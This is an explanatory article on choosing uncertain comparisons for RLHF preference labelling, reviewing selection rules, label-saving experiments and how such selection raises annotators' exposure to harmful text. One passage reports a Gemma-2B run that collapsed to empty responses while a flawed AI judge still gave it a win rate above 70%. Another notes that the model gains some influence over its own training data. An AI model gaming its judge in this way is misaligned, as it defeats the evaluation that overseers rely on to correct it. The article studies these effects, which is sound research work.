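# Hidden costs of uncertainty-seeking queries in preference data collection

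## How does a system choose which comparisons people judge?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these preference comparisons and use them to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses people picked.

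Annotators' time is expensive, and the model could already predict the outcome of many comparisons. Active learning is meant to avoid that waste by letting the model choose which items people label. With preferences, this usually means selecting uncertainty-seeking queries, which are comparisons whose outcome the current model cannot confidently predict. The simple alternative is random selection from the same pool, which is also the baseline for measuring any claimed saving.

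Choosing the comparisons a model is most uncertain about has drawbacks that label counts don't measure. Prompts about violence, abuse or self-harm may be among those where the model predicts judgments worst, in which case annotators read more of that material than they would under random selection. The dataset can also fill with odd or unanswerable cases that ordinary users rarely produce. And because the comparisons people judge depend on the model's current state, the model has some influence over its own training.

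### From verdicts to rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers GPT-4's answer, and that preference is one data point. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer. But the choice is only relative. Lambert, in a book also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that both responses may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the choice between them.

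A reward model turns verdicts into scores. Engineers often start from a pretrained language model, strip off its final layer and attach a small component that outputs one number, the reward, for any prompt and response. The link between rewards and verdicts is an assumption that dates from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends on nothing but the difference between their rewards:

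P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three units higher, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under this formula. The scale has no fixed zero, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change any prediction.

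Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents this way, using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They had to adjust the formula slightly. Annotators could call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each. They could also say the clips were impossible to compare, and the researchers then left that comparison out of the data, even though an annotator had spent time on it. Because people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer, the researchers also assumed a one-in-ten chance that any answer was random.

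Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but defines a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy.

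### The active learning loop

Active learning for preferences repeats a cycle of generating candidate responses, scoring them for uncertainty, selecting which to compare, labelling the comparisons, and retraining. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. For every prompt in a batch, thirty open-weight language models from twelve families each write a response, and a reward model estimates each response's reward with a margin of error. Thirty responses make 435 possible pairs. A selection rule, a formula that most papers call an acquisition function, ranks these pairs and picks one for labelling. A judge then chooses the better response in that pair. The system retrains the reward model on all the verdicts so far and uses its new estimates and margins of error to select pairs in the next batch.

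Retraining matters because comparisons become less informative as the reward model learns. Once it has learned that people nearly always prefer one kind of response to another, comparing the two again adds little information. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) therefore update both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same endless volley. This supports collecting comparisons during training, but random selection can do that just as well, so a selection rule needs a further justification. How much such a rule saves is disputed.

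DPO has no separate reward model to supply the uncertainty scores, so *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) uses the language model being trained as its own reward model when choosing comparisons.

### Selection rules

The simplest rule measures how far a predicted outcome is from certain. If p is the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A, the entropy of the outcome, in bits, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

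Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. In the Stanford lecture *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Truong lists two similar scores: the difference in probability between the two most likely outcomes, and one minus the probability of the most likely outcome. With only two possible outcomes, all three scores rank the candidate comparisons in the same order. Under Bradley–Terry, that order runs from the smallest predicted reward difference to the largest, so selecting by entropy favors predicted near-ties, where annotators are also most likely to make errors.

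Uncertainty can also refer to the language model's own output. *CoAct* (2026), a paper on dividing preference labelling between people and AI, includes among its baselines a rule based on the entropy of that output. High entropy means the model might answer the prompt in many different ways, but it doesn't directly measure uncertainty about which answer people would like.

Other rules need several reward models at once. Engineers train an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or in the verdicts they trained on, and look for comparisons on which the predictions spread out. Write pₖ for the prediction of model k and p̄ for the average prediction. The variance is then

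V = average of (pₖ − p̄)²

Christiano and colleagues used three reward models, each fitted to a resampled copy of the data. They drew ten times as many candidate clip pairs as people would see and kept those for which the models' predictions varied most. Asghari and colleagues attached a hundred small networks to one large shared model, which added well under 5% to the number of parameters. They generated sixteen responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, and sent the pair for which the networks' predictions varied most for judgement.

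Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived a rule from information theory, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Their aim is to ask the question whose answer will, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Done directly, that means updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer, which is far too slow. But the quantity they want is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric, so they can compute it from the side of the answer, where there are only two possibilities. With an ensemble standing in for the range of plausible parameters, it comes to

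I = h(p̄) − average of h(pₖ)

This score is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It is large when the individual models are confident in opposite directions, which leaves their average undecided.

Take two comparisons and an ensemble of five reward models.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the annotator prefers A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
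| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average of the five entropies | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.26 bits |

Entropy ranks the pairs equally, while variance and mutual information both rank pair 2 higher. The effect of a single answer shows why. If the five models start with equal weights of 20% and the annotator prefers A, Bayes' rule scales each model's weight in proportion to the probability it gave that answer. For pair 2, the weight on the model that predicted 0.9 rises to 36%, the weight on the model that predicted 0.1 drops to 4%, and the combined prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.66. For pair 1, every weight stays at 20%, so the label changes nothing even though it costs as much as the label for pair 2.

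### Ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty

Pair 2 shows epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Pair 1 shows ambiguity, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove because people disagree or the responses are equally good. The Bradley–Terry model cannot separate these two causes of ambiguity, since it gives A and B equal rewards both when every annotator is indifferent and when half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.

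An entropy rule can keep selecting an ambiguous pair no matter how many labels it collects. Pair 1 will score a full bit after a thousand labels, just as it did before the first. Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations in which such rules repeatedly chose points from the noisiest region of the data, and they designed BALD to prevent this.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the table suggests. Five models may all predict 0.5 because the question is truly open, or because they share a flaw. The hundred networks in Asghari and colleagues' system all use the same representation of the text from one shared model, so none of them can use a distinction that the representation lacks. The researchers give each network a random component that is never trained, which helps to keep the predictions different where data is sparse, and they leave deeper modelling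 of uncertainty to future work. Christiano and colleagues called their three-model variance a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than random selection. Methods based on mutual information can also fail to separate the two kinds. Researchers often select many items at once with BatchBALD, a version of BALD that scores a whole batch together, and *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that it can confuse them. That result is about classification in general, but a preference comparison is a classification problem with two classes, so there is no obvious reason the result would not apply to preferences.

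BALD also has a limitation that a better ensemble wouldn't fix. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) observe in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that the formula doesn't account for which inputs the model will receive in use. A bizarre prompt that would provide a lot of information about the model's parameters scores well even if nobody will ever type it.

Researchers also disagree about which comparisons are worth collecting. Liu and colleagues give the standard calculation for a simple reward model, where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The information in a comparison is p(1 − p) multiplied by a term that grows with the square of the difference between the two responses' features, the numbers the model uses to represent them. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at an even chance and about 0.01 at 99%, so it favours near-ties. The feature term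 gives little weight to pairs with almost the same text, because their features are also almost the same and comparing them provides very little information, even when p is close to 0.5.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose near-ties for another reason, which is to get the direction of every preference right. Suppose the reward difference for one pair lies somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5, and for another pair between −0.2 and 0.3. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair because its range includes zero. The first range is much wider, but all of it is above zero, so the direction is already settled. Their guarantee assumes that no pair is an exact tie, so enough labels will always settle the direction. Real preference data may contain exact ties, which no number of labels can settle.

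Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, recommend pairs with moderate reward differences, drawn from varied material. Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that select pairs further from a tie, in which one response may turn out much better than the other. In their tests, these rules beat one that maximises uncertainty alone. These methods are all called active learning, but they would give annotators quite different comparisons, so evidence about the side effects of one may not hold for another.

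### Prompts, responses and invented queries

A selection rule can only rank the candidates it receives, so its drawbacks depend heavily on where those candidates come from. In the most restrictive arrangement, the prompts are fixed. Asghari and colleagues go through their training prompts in random order, with one comparison each, and the rule chooses only which two of sixteen responses to show. One prompt asks whether the sentiment of a remark about getting water from lettuce and melons is positive or negative. Among the pairs of responses to it, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and "positive" and "Neutral" had the highest.

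The mix of topics cannot drift in such a system. If 2% of the prompts ask for something dangerous, 2% of the comparisons will be about it. But the responses annotators read can change. Two refusals of a dangerous request are nearly alike, so a rule that favors high variance is more likely to pair a refusal with a response that complies. This follows from how the rule works, but Asghari and colleagues report no test of it.

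When the rule also chooses the prompts, it controls the topics. A common design, which *CoAct* describes among its baselines, works in two stages. It first keeps the prompts on which the language model's output has the highest entropy, then generates a pair of responses to each and keeps the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule of this kind against random selection with equal label budgets and finds random selection hard to beat. If requests for violent fiction or advice on medical dilemmas produce less predictable verdicts than requests for recipes, the rule will select more of them and fewer recipes. This can increase both the harm to annotators and the skew of the dataset, by an amount nobody can determine from the original list of prompts. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work, so their results have little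 bearing on these costs.

A system could also generate its own queries instead of choosing them from a list. Houlsby and colleagues note that for most practical versions of their model the BALD score is a smooth function of the input, so an optimiser can find the most informative query without searching a pool. The equivalent for text would be a language model that writes prompts to make the ensemble's members disagree. A pool of real prompts limits how strange or unpleasant a comparison can be, and generating queries removes that limit. It also gives the learner the most control over what it is trained on.

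A system can influence which comparisons people judge before any selection rule applies. Lambert describes a widespread assumption among developers that the best preference data is "on-policy", meaning the responses come from the current model or a closely related one. The model being trained then writes the responses that people judge, even if someone else wrote every prompt and the pairs are chosen at random.

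### Who answers, and what laboratories disclose

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a task description of one or two sentences and got an answer every three to five seconds. Judging two long responses about tax law takes longer. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models, usually through specialist data companies, and a developer can spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on these datasets. ChatGPT has also at times asked users which of two responses they preferred. Depending on the product, such answers may be used for training or only for evaluation.

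The annotator may also be a model. Melikidze and colleagues use a large language model as the judge. Asghari and colleagues use a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, which scores both responses and then samples a verdict using the Bradley–Terry probability. With an AI judge, nobody has to read harmful text during labelling, which largely removes that burden, but the skew and the learner's influence remain. Christiano and colleagues employed people but used synthetic labels to compare variance-based selection with random selection. A simulator never tires or gets upset, and its mistakes follow the formula exactly, so these experiments can measure savings in labels but not how the work affects people.

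A system can choose the annotator as well as the comparison. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a reliability parameter, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, and then select the most informative combination of annotator and comparison. Many of these methods treat reliability as a fixed trait, though the same person may judge code well and poetry badly.

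There is little public information about production use. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Some open models are better documented. Melikidze and colleagues report that the pipelines behind Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, both from the Allen Institute for AI, apply the same selection strategy to every prompt, regardless of uncertainty.

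Laboratories do study the subject. The 2017 experiments came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and ByteDance's research site lists the paper by Shen and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues took their prompts from an internal repository that Google DeepMind routinely uses for post-training, the stage at which RLHF happens, but they simulated the verdicts. These papers show that laboratories have some ability to use an uncertainty rule to pick comparisons, but they don't establish whether any released model learned from comparisons picked that way.

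The way laboratories buy human data may make frequent updates difficult. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks long, with data arriving in weekly batches and the early weeks spent largely on calibration. Asghari and colleagues' system would update about 300 times over 20,000 comparisons, but a six-week contract leaves time for perhaps five. A laboratory that ran the loop through such a vendor would have to choose each week's comparisons all at once, using a reward model that had not been trained on any of that week's answers.

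## How much labelling does choosing uncertain comparisons save?

Researchers usually state the benefit of a selection rule as a saving in labels. The label-saving factor is the number of labels random selection needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the selection rule needs. A factor of 2 means the rule needs half as many labels as random selection, and a factor below 1 means it needs more. Results so far fall both above and below 1, and the most impressive one comes from an experiment that changed other things besides the selection rule.

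### A tenfold gain with several causes

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the March 2026 paper by Asghari and colleagues, reports the largest measured gain. Its system starts from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and selects the highest-variance pair among sixteen responses for labelling. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that conventional offline training achieved with 200,000. The win rate is the average chance, over 1,000 prompts held back from training, that the judge prefers the trained model's response to one from the same model before RLHF.

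That tenfold gain does not measure how much labelling is saved by choosing uncertain comparisons, because the two systems differ in much more than how they pick pairs. The offline system collects every comparison on responses from the starting model, fits a reward model once, and then trains the language model against it. The new system updates frequently, so each comparison uses responses from the latest version of the language model. It also fixes a common problem with online training, where win rates climb for a while and then crash. The language model learns from the reward model's predicted chance that a response wins its comparison, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues stop the crashes by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to that number.

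They also ran the system without the uncertainty rule, keeping the frequent updates and the nudge but asking about two of the sixteen responses at random. The difference between this version and the full system is what uncertainty-seeking adds. The paper shows the full system ahead, but only as curves on a chart, without numbers. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, also says that online updating by itself helps but doesn't close the gap. The two gains multiply, so if online updating alone cut the labels by a factor of 4, uncertainty-seeking would have to supply another factor of 2.5 to reach the tenfold saving. An even split would be about 3.2 each. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at between 2 and 5, so a factor in that range is a reasonable guess here.

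A laboratory that buys its labels in large batches would probably get less of the total saving. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that retrains from scratch, on fresh responses, after every 25,600 comparisons. At 20,000 labels, the point of the tenfold comparison, that version has not yet retrained.

The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with a million labels achieving as much as a billion, but this is an extrapolation and deserves far less weight than the tenfold figure. The researchers fitted each system's results with the curve w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where w is the win rate, n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants. The projection holds only if the exponent b stays a little more than twice as large for the new system as for the offline one, and the offline curve keeps its shape out to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

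Even the tenfold figure depends on the simulated annotator, which both supplied the labels and graded the win rates, so the experiment measures how quickly a system learns the simulator's preferences. Asghari and colleagues sensibly used a simulator much larger than the model in training, so that its verdicts would be hard to imitate. But those verdicts follow the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumes, and real annotators won't follow it so closely. The result also doesn't show how much labelling would be saved by choosing uncertain prompts. Outsiders will struggle to check these findings because the researchers say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce them.

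### Random selection on an equal budget

A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by a team from South Korea and Canada, found no consistent gain. The team trained four small open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using an online form of DPO in which the current model writes responses and an AI judge labels pairs of them during training. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The widest of those six gaps was for a Qwen3 model on a harmlessness task, which had a win rate of 85% under random selection and 66% under active selection. Each average comes from only three runs, so many of the smaller differences in either direction mean little.

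Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the model took 181 seconds on a graphics processor, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. Christiano and colleagues calculated in 2017 that a training run on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage cost about $36. They concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Spending three extra minutes of computing to avoid one wasted comparison could be worthwhile if the annotator is a tax lawyer, but almost certainly isn't if the annotator is another language model.

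Active selection did have one advantage, which was less model collapse. Training against a flawed judge can make a model collapse, meaning that its score keeps rising while it loses the ability to do anything useful. In one run with Gemma-2B, all sixteen sampled responses were empty strings after 500 steps, yet the judge still gave the model a win rate above 70%. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B under random selection lost an average of 9.6 points on standard ability tests with one judge and 12.4 with another, but it lost almost nothing under active selection. The random-selection averages combine some runs that collapsed completely with others that were fine.

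But this protection was not reliable. On UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, runs collapsed under both methods, and in one combination they collapsed only under active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, which seems a fair reading of three runs per condition.

The experiment is also a poor test of uncertainty-seeking. Like *CoAct*, *Random Is Hard to Beat* first selects high-entropy prompts. *CoAct* then keeps the least certain pairs, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* keeps those with the largest predicted reward difference, where the model is most certain which response is better. Both papers trace their rule to the same 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues. Shen and colleagues also interpret that method's certainty score as a preference for large differences, and they contrast it with entropy sampling.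 The negative result therefore applies to uncertain prompts combined with pairs the model was confident about, and these data don't show which of the two was responsible.

### Quality gaps instead of uncertainty

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing many selection rules on the same prompts and the same thirty models' responses. One rule, InfoMax, selects only for uncertainty. It uses the reward model's margins of error to calculate the highest and lowest plausible chance that response A wins each comparison, then picks the pair with the widest gap between them.

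Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to train a language model on each labelled dataset, then averaged its scores on four tests, which covered school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and human preference (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a fresh reward model on each dataset and scored it on RewardBench 2. The figures below are gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four-test average and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

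| Selection rule | Pair it looks for | Gain on the four tests | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Widest uncertainty about the verdict | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One probably good response and one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
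| DeltaUCB | Largest quality gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Based on repeated runs, Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the four tests and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for training the language model by that standard. It was 0.019 better for training the reward model, just below the 0.02 threshold. If all uncertainty-seeking rules behaved like InfoMax, they would have no benefit to weigh against their drawbacks.

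Double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, the two gap-seeking rules that Melikidze and colleagues designed, did much better, and they still use uncertainty estimates. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they beat random selection with 60,000, so they needed at least 6 times fewer labels. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset, a factor of roughly 1.5. A good part of the advantage on the four tests comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DeltaUCB gained 0.281 and random selection gained 0.077. On school mathematics, the gains were 0.040 and 0.024.

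DeltaQwen seems to weaken the case for uncertainty further, because it needs no labels. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and treats the larger model's response as better. It had the highest average on the four tests, but it worked poorly for training reward models and lost much of its advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods. Still, a developer who only wanted to improve a chatbot with DPO might get most of the improvement without collecting any labels.

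### Older tests and human labels

Doubts about uncertainty-seeking go back to the start of deep learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues tested their variance rule against random selection on eight simulated robotics tasks (700 labels each, averaged over five runs) and several Atari games (5,500 labels each, averaged over three runs). The rule helped in some tasks and hurt in others, but they used it in their main experiments. The synthetic labels always favoured the clip with the higher true score, so human error can't explain the failures.

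The best evidence from human labels is more encouraging, though it doesn't support choosing by uncertainty alone. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called BAL-PM on comparisons of Reddit post summaries that people had already judged. BAL-PM started with 320 labelled comparisons and picked 320 more at a time from a pool of about 92,000, retraining an ensemble after each batch. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's verdicts with the same accuracy, a label-saving factor of about 1.5. When the same models were tested on summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool, the saving was 68%, or a factor of about 3.1.

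BAL-PM adds BALD's mutual information score to a score that rewards prompts unlike those already in the training set. BALD alone saved no labels on the Reddit comparisons, and Melo and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving had found the same in 2022. BALD assumes that the model updates after every answer, so when it picks 320 comparisons at once, it can pick many that address the same uncertainty. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. But the variety score did worse alone than in combination, so the uncertainty score also helped. Performance fell sharply when Melo and colleagues replaced mutual information with plain entropy, which rises with ambiguity in the comparison as well as with the model's own uncertainty.

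These results concern only the reward model. Melo and colleagues measured how much probability it gave to people's actual verdicts, and left for later work whether a language model trained on those verdicts would be any better.

Active selection did worse in a more recent test with human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random versions of several methods on simulated control tasks. With labels from a program, whether active selection helped depended on the task. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method's active version beat its random version. The paper's explanation is that the crowd workers may have wanted different things, which methods that learn a single set of preferences can't represent. However, none of the methods learned the human preferences well, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference,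 and control tasks are very different from judging text.

### Why the results differ

*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that modern language models learn so much before RLHF that they need only light steering, which almost any sample of comparisons will provide. That explanation may be right for the models the paper tested, but the other experiments don't support it as a general one. Asghari and colleagues saw a gain with a nine-billion-parameter model, which is larger than any in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Melo and colleagues found savings of 31% to 33% whether the language model underneath their ensemble had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters. These experiments don't establish what happens with the largest current models.

 

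A better explanation is that the saving depends on what the labels train. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the labels train a reward model, so a comparison is useful if the reward model learns something from it. In DPO, the labels train the language model directly, and it learns little from two nearly equal answers, whichever one wins. InfoMax fits this pattern, since it was about level with random selection for reward models and clearly worse for DPO. But there are exceptions, such as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, in which Ji, He and Gu report matching ordinary DPO with about half the preference queries.

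The pool matters too. Melikidze and colleagues' thirty models range from very weak to strong, so a rule that selects for quality gaps can find very large ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also selects for large gaps in its second stage, but all its candidates for a prompt come from one small model, and even the widest gap among them may be narrow. This difference between the pools could explain why seeking gaps worked in one experiment and not in the other, but that is a conjecture because neither team ran the other's rule on its own pool.

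Some rules also collect labels that reduce real uncertainty but don't help find the best response. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible responses, one good and two equally bad. The system they analyse favours responses whose quality is uncertain relative to a reference response, which in the simplest case is the good one. If the good response doesn't come up early, both bad ones stay uncertain relative to it, so the system keeps producing them and asking people to compare them with each other, which doesn't reveal how either compares with the good response. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the system stays stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as its settings favour reward more strongly. The proof covers an idealised problem with a handful of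 responses. They propose instead comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous version.

Selection rules that take more into account tend to do better. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on two datasets and three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Two rules from classical statistics performed best and most consistently. They weigh how close a comparison is to a tie against how much the two responses differ. Zhao and Jun also report needing fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets, using rules that focus on pairs where it is still unclear which response is preferred.

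The conflicting results on double Thompson sampling are harder to explain. This method draws two reward functions that are plausible under the model and picks the top response under each. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got their best results with it and report high performance with far fewer queries. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, it did worse than random selection, even for training reward models. They found that it often paired two strong answers, which gave the new models little contrast to learn from, but this doesn't explain why it succeeded in the earlier study.

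### What AI judges leave out

The label-saving factor measures the reduction in labels, not in the hours an employer pays for. If people take 50% longer to judge the selected comparisons, a factor of 1.5 saves no working time. None of the experiments with AI judges could have shown this slowdown, because a model doesn't take longer over a difficult choice the way a person does.

Human mistakes could shrink the factor as well. Christiano and colleagues found that on most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The factor is a ratio, so a loss that affected every comparison equally would cancel out, but the factor would shrink if people made more mistakes on the comparisons that the rule selects. For example, if a rule had a factor of 2 with a simulated annotator, and human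 error reduced the value of each selected label to 60% without affecting random ones, the factor would fall to 1.2.

The GPT-5 judges in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also had to return 0 or 1, for one response or the other, whereas the contractors in 2017 could declare a comparison impossible. A rule that tends to select unanswerable comparisons would use part of the labelling budget on labels nobody can use, and forcing a choice hides how many there are.

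The same goes for labellers' distress. *Random Is Hard to Beat* trained models on prompts meant to test harmlessness, including some requests for insults or for help with crimes, and its entropy step chose among those prompts. The researchers didn't control for topic, and had little reason to, because an AI did the judging. If people had done the labelling, any shift toward the worst requests would have been a drawback of the method.

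Even the savings that Melo and colleagues measured on human labels do not reflect how annotators would handle comparisons chosen by BAL-PM. The labels came from annotators who had judged the summaries years before BAL-PM existed, and the method only selected which of those judgments to reveal.

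## Does this selection send more harmful content to annotators?

In content moderation, selecting uncertain examples greatly increases the amount of harmful content sent to annotators. People seldom type threats or graphic violence into a language model, so a moderation classifier, which scores text for harm, receives thousands of recipes and spreadsheet questions for every threat. It soon scores the recipes confidently but remains uncertain about anything that resembles a threat. Selecting for uncertainty therefore skips the recipes and keeps the possible threats, many of which are real.

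The enrichment factor is the share of harmful items among the selected items divided by their share under random selection. If a classifier's scores are accurate, about half the texts it scores at 0.5 are harmful. A rule that picked only those texts would send annotators a batch that was about half harmful, however rare harmful text was in the pool. The enrichment factor would be about 5 in a pool with 10% harmful text and about 50 in a pool with 1%.

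### OpenAI's moderation data

The best figures come from an older system, OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm, so an annotator would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one. For this reason, the team considered active learning necessary.

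To test this, they trained two versions of a classifier, both starting from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. They chose these samples at random for one version and with OpenAI's active strategy for the other.

| Label | Random selection | Active strategy | Enrichment factor |
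|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Any undesired label | 3.4% | about 40% | 11.8 |

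At these rates, a batch of 2,000 contains about 68 harmful texts under random selection and about 800 under the active strategy. The increase included the most severe categories, which rose by factors of 10 to 22. The classifier trained on actively selected texts also improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples.

But these figures come from a strategy that combined three ways of choosing samples, only one of which sought uncertainty. The first chose samples at random, so that some of the data would still match ordinary traffic. The second drew from samples whose harm score was above a threshold in some category, which is a direct search for harmful text. The third, the uncertainty-seeking one, took the samples with scores closest to 0.5. OpenAI then merged the three sets and reweighted them to make the selection more varied.

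Markov and colleagues don't report how many samples each method supplied or how many of those were harmful, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from uncertainty and how much from high harm scores. By a rough calculation, uncertainty could account for much of it. If each method supplied a third of the samples, the random third would be 3.4% harmful, and the other two thirds would have to average about 58% to bring the total to 40%. If the uncertain samples were 50% harmful, as they would be if the classifier's scores were accurate, the high-scoring ones would be about 67% harmful, and uncertainty-seeking alone would have an enrichment factor of about 15. But the real proportions changed over time, and a classifier that starts from public data may score real traffic inaccurately.

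*Is More Data Better?* (Kirk, Vidgen and Hale, 2022) provides cleaner evidence, because its main rule simply picked the texts the classifier was least confident about. The study used two existing datasets, Wikipedia editors' comments labelled for personal attacks and tweets labelled for abuse and hate speech. Each was used to build pools of 20,000 texts with 50%, 10% or 5% abuse. Random selection reproduced the pool's share of abuse. The uncertainty rule moved toward an even split between abusive and harmless text, which would be an enrichment factor of 10 in a pool with 5% abuse. Selecting uncertain texts can therefore concentrate harmful material even when no one is deliberately searching for it.

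### Fewer labels, but more harm in each batch

Kirk and colleagues nonetheless see active learning as a way to protect annotators. Labelling abuse can cause psychological harm, they argue, and most researchers working on abuse detection pursue accuracy with little regard for how many texts people must read. Their classifier, a small pretrained language model, started with 20 labelled texts and received 50 more at a time. It needed only 170 to 300 labels, depending on the pool, to reach 90% of the accuracy score it got from all 20,000. In the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, it scored 0.855 with 2,000 selected labels and 0.807 with the full set. Annotators who label an entire 5% pool read 1,000 abusive texts, while those who label 300 texts read at most 300, even if every text selected is abusive.

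Oghaz and Garibay (2022), in *Dominant Set-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, make the same argument about hate speech. They add that uncertainty scores are unreliable when there are few labels, and that rules based on them tend to pick outliers in the early rounds. Abusive content may therefore take some time to become concentrated in the selected texts.

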